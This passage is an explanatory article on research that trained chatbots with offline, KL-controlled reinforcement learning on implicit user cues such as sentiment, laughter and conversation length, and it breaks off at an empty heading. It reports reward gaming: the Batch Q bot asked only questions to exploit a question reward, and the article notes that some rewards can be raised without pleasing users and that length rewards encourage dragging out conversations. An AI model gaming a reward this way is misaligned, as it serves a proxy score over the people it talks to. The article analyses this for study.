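# Rewarding chatbots for users' sentiment, laughter and conversation length, with KL-controlled offline reinforcement learning

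## Background: chatbots, rewards and learning from logged conversations

Reinforcement learning from implicit feedback trains a chatbot without asking anyone to grade it. Software looks for signs in the conversation that the user is enjoying it, such as positive sentiment, laughter or a long exchange, and converts them into a number called the reward. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of reply that tend to lead to higher rewards.

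In 2019 and 2020 a group from MIT and Google Research applied this idea to logs of live conversations. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), a preprint from that June, set out the method. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presented a reworked version with a larger log at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Training for reward alone could make the chatbots produce gibberish, so the group added a penalty for moving away from the original language model. A similar penalty is now common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers.

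### The next word as an action

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. A chatbot built on one writes its reply a word at a time: it picks a word using those probabilities, adds the word to the text and works out fresh probabilities for the one after. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which include punctuation marks, but for these chatbots a token is usually a whole word.)

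Developers normally train such a model by imitation, adjusting it to give high probability to the replies people wrote in a large collection of dialogue. The model learns grammar and some sense of topic, but it also replies "I don't know" very often. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) attributed this to the training objective, which gives the phrase high probability because it is common in the data and fits almost any question, even though it closes down the conversation.

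Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with a score. Its vocabulary carries over to chat fairly directly:

- The **state** is the conversation so far.
- An **action** is the choice of the next word.
- The **policy**, written π(a|s), is the rule for choosing. It gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*, so a language model already is a policy, just one that nobody has yet tuned for reward.
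- The **reward** is the number that comes back. In this project most of it depends on the person, who reads the finished reply and types something in return.

A word chosen now may bring a reward only later, so the learner tries to maximize a sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Both papers set γ to 0.5. Each step is one word, so a reward ten words ahead counts for about a thousandth of its full value.

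These chatbots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, whereas Jaques and colleagues point out that a typical game-playing task might offer eight actions. A 30-token reply can therefore take roughly 10¹²⁹ forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and no log of human conversations will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Why learn from logs, and why without ratings

People give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a button or filling in a rating. Software infers implicit feedback from how they behave. Jaques and colleagues preferred implicit feedback because, they argued, rating by hand does not scale. Users find clicking tedious and mostly don't do it, but every message they type gives some indication of their mood.

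A service with millions of users would collect plenty of ratings even if few of them left any, but a research site with tens of thousands of exchanges would not. Implicit feedback has a different problem, since somebody must decide in advance what a laugh or a long chat means.

In online learning, the model talks to people, collects reward, updates itself and talks again. In offline learning (the 2019 paper calls it "batch"), it gets a fixed log of past conversations and no new ones until training is over. The group chose offline learning because it worried that a chatbot which learns live can be taught abuse. Its example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay drew on its exchanges with users, some of whom set out to corrupt it. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the bot became a Holocaust-denying racist and was deactivated within 24 hours. In *Learning from Tay’s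 introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologized for the tweets and promised to bring the bot back only when the company could better anticipate "malicious intent".

Learning offline doesn't remove this danger by itself, since logged conversations can be just as offensive as live ones. But it lets developers clean the data before training and test the finished model before releasing it to the public. The drawback is that users' reactions can't correct the model's mistakes during training. If the model comes to overrate an odd phrase, it can't try the phrase on a user and learn from a confused reply.

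### Measuring drift: KL divergence

Anyone who wants to keep a trained policy near the original model needs a measure of how far it has moved. The group used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy *q* and a prior *p* (the pretrained language model, kept frozen) it is

D_KL[q‖p] = Σ q(x) (ln q(x) − ln p(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *x*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

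Suppose the text so far is "I am so" and only two words can follow, "happy" and "tired". The prior gives each a probability of 0.5. After training on users' reactions, the policy gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 and "tired" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the policy had kept both probabilities at 0.5, the divergence would be zero.

If the prior had instead favoured "tired" by 0.9 to 0.1, the same trained policy would be 1.76 nats away from it, almost five times as far. The measure depends on how unlikely the policy's now-preferred words were under the prior, and it grows without limit as the prior's probability for such a word approaches zero. It also adds up over a reply, so thirty words at 0.37 nats each come to about 11 nats. KL-control, the group's central technique, amounts to maximizing reward minus this quantity.

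### Earlier attempts to reward a chatbot

Researchers were already rewarding chatbots for good conversation before 2019. Li and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand, combining three scores. The first penalised replies that invited a dull answer, judged against a list of eight such answers. The second penalised a speaker for saying nearly the same thing twice in a row. The third, which carried half of the total weight, favoured replies that fitted the preceding turns. They then trained the chatbot to increase the combined score in conversations of up to five turns between two copies of itself. No person took part in this process, so the chatbot could learn only what the formulas captured.

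Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that Microsoft's companion chatbot had reached more than 660 million people since its launch in China in 2014. They measured its success by conversation turns per session, which averaged 23. They averaged over one to six months because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a single chat but make people less likely to return.

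Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, came closer to learning from users' reactions. Their chatbot estimated from the conversation how satisfied the user was. When the estimate was high, the user's messages became new examples to imitate; when it was low, the chatbot apologized and asked what it should have said instead. The chatbot still learned by imitation, because they used the satisfaction estimate to decide which examples went into the training set and did not train the model to maximize it.

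In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot to maximize a simulated user's sentiment. They trained a model to predict how positive the next human message would be, with about 71% accuracy, and used the prediction as the reward. They compared this chatbot with a second one, rewarded for the positive tone of its *own* replies. When a speaker described freezing when their turn came on a roller coaster, the second chatbot answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while the one rewarded for the speaker's predicted mood answered "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Crowd workers scored the chatbot rewarded for predicted mood higher for empathy, at 3.33 against 3.18 on a five-point scale, across only 50 sampled dialogues. The distinction between rewarding what the user says (a user reward) and rewarding the bot's own text (a bot reward) recurs throughout the MIT and Google project.

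Jaques and colleagues cite 2008 work by Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, who learned from fixed logs by combining reinforcement learning with supervised learning to keep a dialogue system close to its training data. Jaques and colleagues said their own contribution was to combine offline reinforcement learning with implicit signals from conversations with real people.

### The chatbots of 2019

The model under training was a Variational Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder (VHRED), which Serban, Sordoni and colleagues introduced in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016). It consists of three recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. The encoder reads the latest message word by word, the context network updates once per message to keep track of the conversation, and the decoder writes the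 reply. Before each reply, the model also draws a random vector from a normal distribution that depends on the conversation so far, and the decoder uses that vector throughout the reply. Serban and colleagues compare the draw to deciding on a reply's topic or sentiment before choosing its words.

The group's VHRED had 76.6 million parameters and could write at most 30 tokens per reply. It discarded anything said more than five utterances earlier, so the input to a chatbot rewarded for long conversations did not show how long the current one had lasted.

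The group used two sources for pretraining, the Cornell collection of film dialogue and a set of 109,000 conversations from Reddit's r/CasualConversation forum. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) assembled the Reddit set in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. People who chatted with both kinds of model rated the Reddit-trained ones significantly higher, and the 2020 paper started its reinforcement learning from the best Reddit-trained model.

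The case for VHRED itself is weaker. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), another paper from the group, says that Ghandeharioun and colleagues found VHRED the most effective of several related designs. But when they analysed user ratings, they found no significant difference between the three designs they compared.

None of these chatbots was good. Reddit-trained VHRED models scored between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7 for quality in that study. In one sample chat, a user asks the bot how it is doing, and it replies that it is "going to be a pharmacist one day at a time." Reinforcement learning started from models of this quality, which matters when judging what the rewards achieved.

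### The neural.chat platform and its logs

To collect conversations, Jaques and colleagues built a website, neural.chat, where people could type to a chatbot and get replies in real time. Over several months they hosted more than 40 models there, which differed in design and training data and so in the kind of language they produced. The method's name includes "way off-policy" because the policy being trained had to learn from conversations that very different policies had conducted.

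Users could vote on each of the chatbot's replies by clicking an up or down arrow beside it. After at least three turns, they could close the chat and rate the bot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. For their evaluation, Ghandeharioun and colleagues recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and from their own institution. The participants' chats averaged 5.43 responses. A "longer conversation" in this setting therefore means a few more turns with an experimental chatbot, rather than the months-long attachments that XiaoIce's designers had in mind.

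The 2019 preprint used 14,232 pairs of user input and chatbot response. The 2020 paper started with 46,061 pairs and kept 45,179 after filtering out profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs. The filter removed only about 2% of the log, but it was meant to keep the training data from producing another Tay. The conversations contained names, ages and locations, and the group said in 2020 that it could not release them in that form. Outsiders could therefore inspect the code but not rerun the training on the same log.

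The base model also changed, from an enlarged VHRED in 2019, with extra layers trained to recognize the sentiment and meaning of each message, to the plain 76.6-million-parameter version in the main experiments of 2020. An appendix to the 2020 paper also reports trials with the enlarged model, now at 95.4 million parameters and called VHRED-EI. Jaques and colleagues present these trials as a second set of experiments with similar findings, but the average ratings are the same as in the preprint for the methods that appear in both papers. The appendix repeats the preprint's experiments, so the two papers together contain two rounds of human ratings, not three.

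## How sentiment, laughter, conversation length and repetition were turned into rewards

Jaques and colleagues described reliably detecting a person's enjoyment from the text of a chat as an unsolved problem. As a first step, they wrote a set of simple functions that each give a numerical score to an exchange from the log.

The scores are divided into user rewards, bot rewards and interaction rewards, which compare the bot's reply with the user message just before it. These groups differ in how a chatbot can raise its score. The laughter reward depends on the user typing something like "haha", so the bot can earn it only by writing things that people laugh at. The question reward depends on the bot's own words, so the bot can earn it by ending every reply with a question mark, whatever the user thinks of the reply. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues described this reward as "easily exploitable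 by the agent itself". They counted similarity to the user's message among the rewards that depend on the user, though a bot can also raise that score by repeating the user's words.

### Sentiment

The group scored sentiment with DeepMoji, a model that Felbo and colleagues had trained in 2017 on a very large number of tweets to predict the emojis in them. For any message, DeepMoji gives a probability for each of the 64 most common emojis. The group assigned each emoji a weight, higher for more positive ones, and took the weighted sum:

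sentiment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

In an invented example, a message gets a probability of 0.5 for a heart, 0.3 for a smile and 0.2 for a crying face, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Its sentiment is then 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.55. The group set the real weights by hand after watching how DeepMoji handled messages from online chat.

Predicting emojis has an advantage over counting happy and sad words, because people often mark sarcasm with an emoji. Jaques and colleagues note that DeepMoji did very well on benchmarks for irony and sarcasm, but those results came from transfer learning, which adapts the model to each task. The group instead applied its own weights directly to the emoji probabilities. Scoring messages one at a time also loses the context. "Sure, that makes perfect sense" is a compliment after a sensible reply but sarcasm after a nonsensical one, which these bots often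 produced.

A harder problem is that the score measures the tone of the user's message, not their opinion of the bot. Someone whose dog has just died will write sad messages even to a kind listener. The psychology research the group cites is about active listening, in which attention to emotion helps people feel understood. A reward for positive replies could instead favour a bot that changes the subject when a user is sad.

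The 2019 mixture included a second score, sentiment transition, which partly addresses this. It checks whether the most positive point in the conversation came after the most negative one, on the reasoning that mood should improve as people talk. A user who arrives upset and leaves slightly less upset passes. But a user who is cheerful throughout fails if their warmest message comes first, and a bot that insults people and then apologizes might pass. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' study of chatbot evaluation used the same name for a different measure, the change in the user's sentiment from just before a bot reply to just after it.

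In 2020 the group also used the DeepMoji score of the bot's own replies as a reward. Shin and colleagues had used this kind of reward for the less empathetic of their two chatbots.

### Laughter

To measure laughter, Jaques and colleagues counted how often "ha" occurred in the user's response. By 2020 they were counting several strings that indicate laughter, such as "ha" and "lol". They cite research by Robert Provine and Jennifer Hay that links laughter to affiliation and solidarity between people.

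Read literally, the 2019 definition would find laughter in "I hate that", because a plain substring search would match the "ha" in "hate" and "that". It would also match "what", "have" and "chat". The group's public code might show how laughter was counted. Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Chat*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, reproduces the README from a copy of that code. The README gives installation steps for TorchMoji, a version of DeepMoji, and for InferSent, the sentence model behind the 2019 similarity reward, but doesn't define the laughter count.

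Jaques and colleagues probably counted "ha" only where it stood for a laugh, though their published definition doesn't include that condition. A plain substring search would have found laughter all the time, because "ha" appears in "that", "what" and "have", which are among the most common words in English. But they described laughter as "an extremely rare event" in conversations with the trained bots, and only some of the bots elicited any.

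Even a perfect count of laughs would not show why people laughed. People also type "haha" to be polite, to soften a complaint or to end a conversation ("haha ok, gotta go"), and the bot gets the same reward as it does for real amusement. They may also be laughing at the bot's mistakes. A user who was told that the bot would be "a pharmacist one day at a time" could easily have typed "hahaha", which would have rewarded the bot for a malfunction.

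### Conversation length and words elicited

The group took the number of turns as a sign of engagement, following the designers of XiaoIce and earlier work on human–robot interaction. Since length belongs to a whole conversation and the training needed a reward for each reply, they shared it out. In a conversation of *N* utterances, utterance *n* receives

γ^(N−n) · N, for n < N.

With the discount γ at 0.5, the fifth utterance in a six-utterance conversation gets a reward of 3, the fourth 1.5, the third 0.75, the second 0.38 and the first 0.19.

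These rewards add up to about 5.8, and for a twelve-utterance conversation the sum is about 12. Longer conversations have a higher total reward, as intended, but the reward for an early reply falls as the conversation gets longer. The reward for an opening line is 1 if the chat stops after two utterances, 0.19 if it reaches six and 0.006 if it reaches twelve, because each extra utterance halves the discount factor while *N* grows by only one. Most of the reward goes to what the bot said shortly before the conversation ended.

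In principle the learning algorithm could correct for this, since it also credits a reply with later rewards. But it halves those rewards for every word, so very little would reach an opening line. A larger γ would have worked better. At 0.9, the reward for the first utterance rises until the conversation is about ten utterances long.

The other engagement score, words elicited, is the number of words in the user's response. A long response scores high whether the user is telling the bot about a holiday or explaining again that it hasn't answered their question.

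### Similarity, questions and repetition

Jaques and colleagues cite evidence that people who match each other's language style are more likely to start a relationship and stay in it. They wrote that a chatbot would ideally adapt its style to each new user, but theirs had trouble staying on topic for more than a few utterances, so they rewarded similarity of meaning instead. This makes practical sense, but the evidence they cite is for matching style, which this reward doesn't measure.

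To compute the reward for similarity in meaning, a sentence-embedding model turns the user's message and the bot's reply into lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar. The closer they are, the higher the reward. The group used InferSent for this in 2019 and the Universal Sentence Encoder in 2020, when it also added a simpler reward for word overlap. A bot that repeated the user's message word for word would score extremely well on both.

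The question reward has two parts. A reply gets 0.5 if it contains *how*, *what*, *where*, *why*, *when* or *who*, and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. The group's justification is that asking questions is an active-listening skill, linked to attentiveness and responsiveness. "What happened next?" gets the full 1, and so does a bare "what?". "Did your sister get the job?" is a good question, but it gets only 0.5 because it has none of the listed words. "I know how you feel" isn't a question, but it also gets 0.5 because it contains *how*.

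In 2020, the group added two repetition rewards to the mixture. One counts the non-unique words within a single reply, and the other counts them across the conversation. Both ignore stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and carry a minus sign, so less repetition means a higher score. The group based these rewards on earlier dialogue research, which had found that people prefer less repetitive bots. The rewards discourage mindless loops, but a bot discussing someone's dog will also lose points for saying "dog" in every reply, even though the similarity rewards encourage it to stay on the subject. Because the score is a count, a long reply has more chances to lose points than a short one.

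### The weights, and one exchange scored

The group added the scores together using fixed weights. The 2019 weights appear here to three decimals.

| Reward | Type | 2019 weight | 2020 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | User | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment transition | User | 0.142 | – |
| User laughter | User | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | User | 0.148 | – |
| Conversation length | User | 0.120 | – |
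| Similarity of meaning | Interaction | 0.138 | 0.15 |
| Word overlap | Interaction | – | 0.15 |
| Questions | Bot | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | Bot | – | 0.10 |
| Repetition within a reply | Bot | – | 0.15 |
| Repetition across the conversation | Bot | – | 0.15 |

Somebody probably chose the 2019 weights as round numbers and then normalized them, rather than finding them by optimization. Jaques and colleagues printed the weights to as many as eight decimals, and dividing 1.7, 1.5, 1.66, 1.54, 1.54, 1.6 and 1.3 by their sum reproduces every digit. For 2020, the group tried three sets of weights, including a uniform one, and kept the set whose chatbots seemed best when group members talked to them.

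In 2019, about 70% of the reward weight was on what the user did. By 2020 this had fallen to 20%, with 30% on similarity to the user's message and 50% on the bot's own text. In principle, a bot could therefore raise the rewards that made up 80% of the 2020 weight without affecting the user at all.

An invented exchange shows how the pieces combine. A user writes "i had a long day at work". The bot answers "oh no! what happened at work?", and the user replies "haha my boss lost his keys again, we all had to wait outside". Assume that:

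- sentiment runs from −1 to 1, with 0.4 for the user's reply and −0.2 for the bot's;
- similarity of meaning is 0.6;
- word overlap is the share of the bot's words that also appear in the user's first message, here two out of six;
- "haha" counts as two laughs;
- the bot has already said "work" once in this conversation;
- the scores go into the sum without rescaling.

With the 2020 weights, laughter contributes 0.20, the question 0.10, similarity of meaning 0.09, word overlap 0.05 and user sentiment 0.04. The bot loses 0.02 for its own gloomy tone and 0.15 for repeating "work", so the total is 0.31. If the user had replied "haha ok bye", with a sentiment of 0.2, the total would have been 0.29. An anecdote and a polite exit score almost the same because the 2020 mixture no longer includes any reward for length or for words elicited.

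The 2019 weights give a very different result. If this was the fifth of six utterances and the conversation passed the sentiment-transition test, for a score of 1, the total is about 3.0, of which 1.9 comes from the thirteen words in the user's reply. Using these raw counts, a reply of twenty furious words (sentiment −1) would receive 2.8 from sentiment and word count combined, while a reply of five delighted words (sentiment 1) would receive 0.9.

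The outcome depends heavily on the last assumption in the list. Jaques and colleagues don't specify how they scaled the scores before adding them. They report results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average, and may have standardized the training rewards the same way. That would have kept the word count from outweighing the other scores. Without knowing the scaling, readers can't tell from the weights how much each cue mattered in training.

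### Do the cues track satisfaction?

Jaques and colleagues based the 2019 rewards on psychology and earlier dialogue research. For the 2020 rewards, they computed about 30 candidate scores and compared them with the up and down votes users had given individual replies. Besides the rewards already described, the candidates included the length of the bot's replies, a toxicity score, and specificity, which favours rarer words over vacuous phrases. The group calculated each candidate's average z-score for upvoted, downvoted and unrated replies, and looked for candidates that scored higher on the upvoted ones.

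User sentiment, user laughter and both similarity measures passed, but conversation length and specificity did not, and the group left them out of the final eight.

In their appendix, Jaques and colleagues name sentiment, laughter and the two kinds of repetition as the four bot rewards that correlated with users' votes. They don't explain why the final eight rewards include questions instead of the bot's laughter. Users also voted rarely in the 2019 trials, even less often than they laughed. The chat page also displayed the sentiment that DeepMoji had detected in users' messages, which may have affected what they typed.

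The test was close to unfair for conversation length, because users vote on single replies, while the length formula gives most of its reward to replies near the end of a chat. Upvoted replies would score higher only if people tended to upvote in the last few turns of long conversations. The result is a reason to doubt this way of dividing up the reward, but it is weak evidence about whether people stay longer in conversations they enjoy.

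Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 conversations with the highest quality ratings to the 100 with the lowest. In the highly rated ones, people stayed longer, typed more words and expressed more positive sentiment, and the bot's replies were closer in meaning to what the user had said. Many people left soon after writing something negative. Better conversations may be longer mainly because people leave bad ones, in which case making a chat longer wouldn't necessarily make it better.

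In the same study, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict people's quality ratings from sentiment, laughter, similarity, questions and words typed. They fitted it once for each chatbot, leaving out that chatbot's conversations. They then had the chatbot talk to itself in 100 ten-turn conversations and used the regression to predict its quality from them. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at above 0.7, compared with below 0.5 for earlier automatic measures.

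This is decent evidence that the cues carry information about quality, but it comes from comparing about a dozen chatbots. With 12 chatbots, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The evidence also applies to the combination of cues rather than to each cue separately. Several of the cues overlap, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised against interpreting the individual coefficients.

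More importantly, nobody had trained those chatbots with reinforcement learning to raise the score. A cue that tracks quality across ordinary bots can stop tracking it once a bot is trained to optimize for it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues thought the combined score would be harder to exploit than a single cue because its parts conflict with each other. They still urged caution about using it as a training target, since in self-play a bot can raise the score by agreeing with itself. They suggested having the bot talk to a different model or to a fixed copy of itself, or adding a second model that learns to tell real conversations from fake ones.

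The evidence on conversation length is more complicated in a much larger public test of chatbots, the Alexa Prize, a university competition run by Amazon. People in the United States talked to a randomly chosen bot through their Alexa devices until they wanted to stop, and could then rate it. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Stanford's 2019 entry, which had an average rating of 3.6 out of 5. The median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 16 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than 12 minutes.

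Ratings of the Stanford bot rose with the number of turns and then fell. Paranjape and colleagues suggested that the bot ran out of material and seemed less novel to people who stayed long enough. An earlier analysis across all Alexa Prize bots had found that longer conversations got higher ratings. Both findings can be true if most conversations end before a bot runs out of material. But a reward that increases with every turn would encourage a chatbot to prolong conversations even after people's ratings start to fall.

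The length of users' messages was even less reliable. In ConvAI2, another chatbot competition, users who wrote longer messages gave higher ratings. With the Stanford bot, ratings rose only until users' messages averaged about 12 characters, and then declined. Paranjape and colleagues attributed this to the bot, which often asked questions with one-word answers and struggled to understand anything longer. They also found that users who complained, gave commands or asked open-ended questions tended to give lower ratings. They reasoned that people take more control of a conversation when they don't like where it's going.

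## Why ordinary Q-learning fails on logged conversations

Once every exchange in the log had a reward, Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They called this baseline Batch Q. The resulting chatbot wrote mostly nonsense.

### How Q-learning passes a reward backwards

Q-learning trains a network to estimate a Q-value for every possible next word. This is the total discounted reward the chatbot can expect if it picks that word now and the best available words afterwards. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation:

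Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where *s′* is the conversation after the chatbot has added word *a*, and the maximum runs over every word *a′* that could come next. With γ at 0.5, a word is worth its immediate reward plus half the value of the best word that could follow it. Training takes a word from the log, computes the right-hand side (the target) and moves the estimate for that word towards it. A slowly changing copy of the network, the target network, supplies the values on the right. Jaques and colleagues started both networks from the pretrained language model, so at first their outputs were scores for how likely each word was and had nothing to do with reward.

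For most words in a reply, the next state is the same text with one more word. After the last word, the user answers before the bot writes again, so the next state also includes the user's message. The target for that last word is the reward computed from the user's message plus half the value of the best opening word for the bot's next reply.

Suppose the bot writes "tell me more." as four tokens, counting the full stop. The user's answer gives a reward of 0.3, and the network's estimate for the best opening of the bot's next reply is 0.2. The target for the full stop is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the logged words also have the highest estimates at each step, the targets are 0.2 for "more", 0.1 for "me" and 0.05 for "tell".

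The target for "me" uses whichever of the 20,000 words has the highest estimate after "tell me", even if no bot ever said it. If the network's estimate for "pharmacist" in that position is wrongly 3, the target for "me" is 1.5 instead of 0.1.

### What a discount of 0.5 does to credit

The example puts the entire reward on the last token, so the first word of a 30-token reply gets about two billionths of it, and the chatbot learns almost nothing about how to begin a long reply. Jaques and colleagues didn't specify in their 2020 paper how they divided a reward among the tokens of a reply, and the choice makes a large difference. If every token received the full reward, any word with several more to follow would be worth about twice the reward (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Opening words would then get plenty of credit, but so would every other word, including those that had nothing to do with the user's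 reaction.

Under either arrangement, the first words of a ten-token reply get almost no credit for what happens one turn later. With this discount, the chatbot was mostly learning to get a good reaction to its current message, although Jaques and colleagues present reinforcement learning as the only available way to maximize users' feedback over a whole conversation.

Word-level training has to assign individual words rewards that reflect several turns of conversation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, by the same group, discusses this difficulty and instead applies rewards to whole utterances.

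### Words the log never tried

The 2020 log had 45,179 replies of at most 30 tokens each, or at most 1.4 million word choices. Since the state includes the recent conversation, hardly any state occurs twice after the first few words. For a typical state, the log contains the outcome of only one word, and the network has to estimate the values of the other 19,999 words in the vocabulary from similar cases in its training data.

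In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error, in which the network gives unrealistic values to choices that are rare or missing in the data. They attributed the error partly to missing data and partly to having too few samples to show what usually follows a choice. Training also fits the estimates to the choices that are common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy makes.

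The problem appeared in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents trained simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. When the controlling agent overrated a movement, it tried it and got data that corrected the estimate. The passive agent never got data about its own mistakes. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert controller. It soon preferred movements the expert never made, because the data contained nothing to correct its high estimates for them.

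Offline learning can work when the log covers a wide enough range of behavior. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues, who trained standard algorithms on the complete 50-million-step history of an Atari-playing agent, from its clumsy early play to its later skilled play, and roughly matched online learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues instead used 10 million steps from a single partly trained player, the standard algorithms did poorly. The neural.chat log was varied because it came from more than 40 models, but it was far smaller than either Atari dataset and had to cover a vastly larger set of choices.

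### Why the errors turn into overestimates

Extrapolation errors can go in either direction, but Q-learning takes the maximum over all words, which tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose every word has a true value of 0 and each estimate is off by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.4 with eight words to choose from and about 4.0 with 20,000.

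The Bellman equation then passes the error back. Half of the 4.0 carries over to the previous word, making its target too high by 2.0. If each step adds a new overestimate of 4.0, the target error grows to 3.0 one word earlier, then 3.5, and levels off at 4.0. With a discount of 0.99, which is common for games, it would level off near 400. So the low discount, which gives opening words little credit, also limits the damage from bad estimates.

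Real errors aren't independent, because one network produces all the estimates and gives similar words similar values. This makes the maximum less extreme than in the example. But the estimates tend to be worst for the words with the least data, so the word with the highest estimate will often make no sense in context.

In online learning, overestimates can be useful because they lead the learner to explore choices it knows little about. A learner trained on a fixed log can't try those choices, so its overestimates remain uncorrected.

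### What Batch Q said

When a user greeted Batch Q with "hey, what's up?", its reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". After the user agreed to talk, it wrote "where did you say to me?" and then "you are so good for you". Jaques and colleagues report that Batch Q only asked questions and used the maximum of 30 tokens every time.

The paper describes the bot's questions as a trivial exploit of the question reward. This reward depends only on the bot's own words, a flaw that more data would not have fixed, so even a learner with perfect Q-values might well have found the same exploit.

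The nonsense has a different cause. "Where did you say to me?" earns the same question reward as "where did you grow up?", so the chatbot could learn to prefer the sensible question only from users' reactions. Jaques and colleagues note that Batch Q's unrealistic language doesn't appear in the log, which means the log contains no reactions to it. The 2020 repetition rewards would not have helped much either, because they ignore stop words, and phrases such as "you are so" are mostly stop words.

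The question reward doesn't explain the length of the replies, since a reply gets the full reward for a single question. The maximum may also be responsible for the length. The chatbot ends a reply only when its value estimate for the end marker is higher than for every other token. Nearly every logged reply has an end marker, so that estimate should be fairly accurate, but the log hardly covers thousands of the other tokens, and one of them will usually have a higher estimate.

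Training also did nothing to keep Batch Q's output grammatical. Jaques and colleagues tracked each model's KL divergence from its pretrained language model during training. The models without a KL penalty diverged quickly and kept diverging throughout.

### Taking the lowest of five estimates

One remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic. Jaques and colleagues did this with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use it during training to prevent overfitting, but it can also give a rough measure of uncertainty: if the output changes a lot depending on which units are off, the network probably has little evidence for it. They ran the target network five times, with a different random set of units off each time, and kept the lowest value:

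Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1, …, 5 of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the pattern of dropped units in run *i*. If a familiar word gets 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, its value becomes 0.9. A strange word that gets 3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 has a higher average, but its value becomes −1.0.

In the earlier example with 20,000 worthless words, taking the lowest of five independent estimates for each word would reduce the average maximum from 4.0 to about 1.2. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because the five runs use the same weights, learned from the same log. If the network has wrongly learned that "you are so good" is valuable wherever it appears, all five runs may repeat the error. Taking the lowest estimate also adds no information about grammar. In the human trials, adding this technique to Batch Q did not make it a good conversationalist.

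### Limiting the choice to plausible words

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed a more direct solution, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the log, samples several candidates from that model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the log when it samples only one candidate, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates grows. They designed it for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, so it also includes a small network that adjusts each candidate slightly. In their robot simulations, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every task.

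Jaques and colleagues adapted BCQ for words as discrete BCQ, or DBCQ. They used the pretrained language model to propose candidate words, kept the dropout minimum, and removed the adjustment network because a word can't be adjusted slightly. DBCQ's replies were close to random, even though a fluent language model proposed every word.

Jaques and colleagues explain that DBCQ's Q-network ignores the language model's probabilities. As training moves the Q-network away from the language model, its values for the words the language model proposes become unrealistic, which leads to bad choices. Suppose the language model gives "you" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 thinly over hundreds of other words. Ten samples might contain "you" six times and four other words once each. If the Q-values are mostly noise, each of the five distinct candidates is about equally likely to be chosen,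 so the chance of "you" falls from 60% to about 20%. One odd word is harmless, but the language model then has to continue from a sentence it would rarely have produced, so its next proposals are even stranger.

DBCQ's failure is weak evidence against BCQ in general. Fujimoto approved the DBCQ algorithm in correspondence with Jaques and colleagues. But a few months after the 2019 preprint, Fujimoto and colleagues called it a "naïve variant" in their Atari benchmark and published a different discrete version. Their version considers an action only if its probability is more than a set fraction of the most likely action's probability. The fraction was 0.3 in their tests, so in the example above a word would need a probability above 0.18, and "you" would be the only choice.

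Fujimoto and colleagues' version beat every other method on all nine Atari games, including KL-control, the approach Jaques and colleagues preferred. KL-control often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates fell without limit, although it did well on the two games where the estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues did little tuning and used a discount of 0.99. Pessimism at every step accumulates about a hundred times more at 0.99 than at 0.5, which may be part of the reason for the collapse. The benchmark suggests that KL-control is sensitive to its settings. It doesn't show which method is better for chat, because it included only games.

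### CartPole and Acrobot

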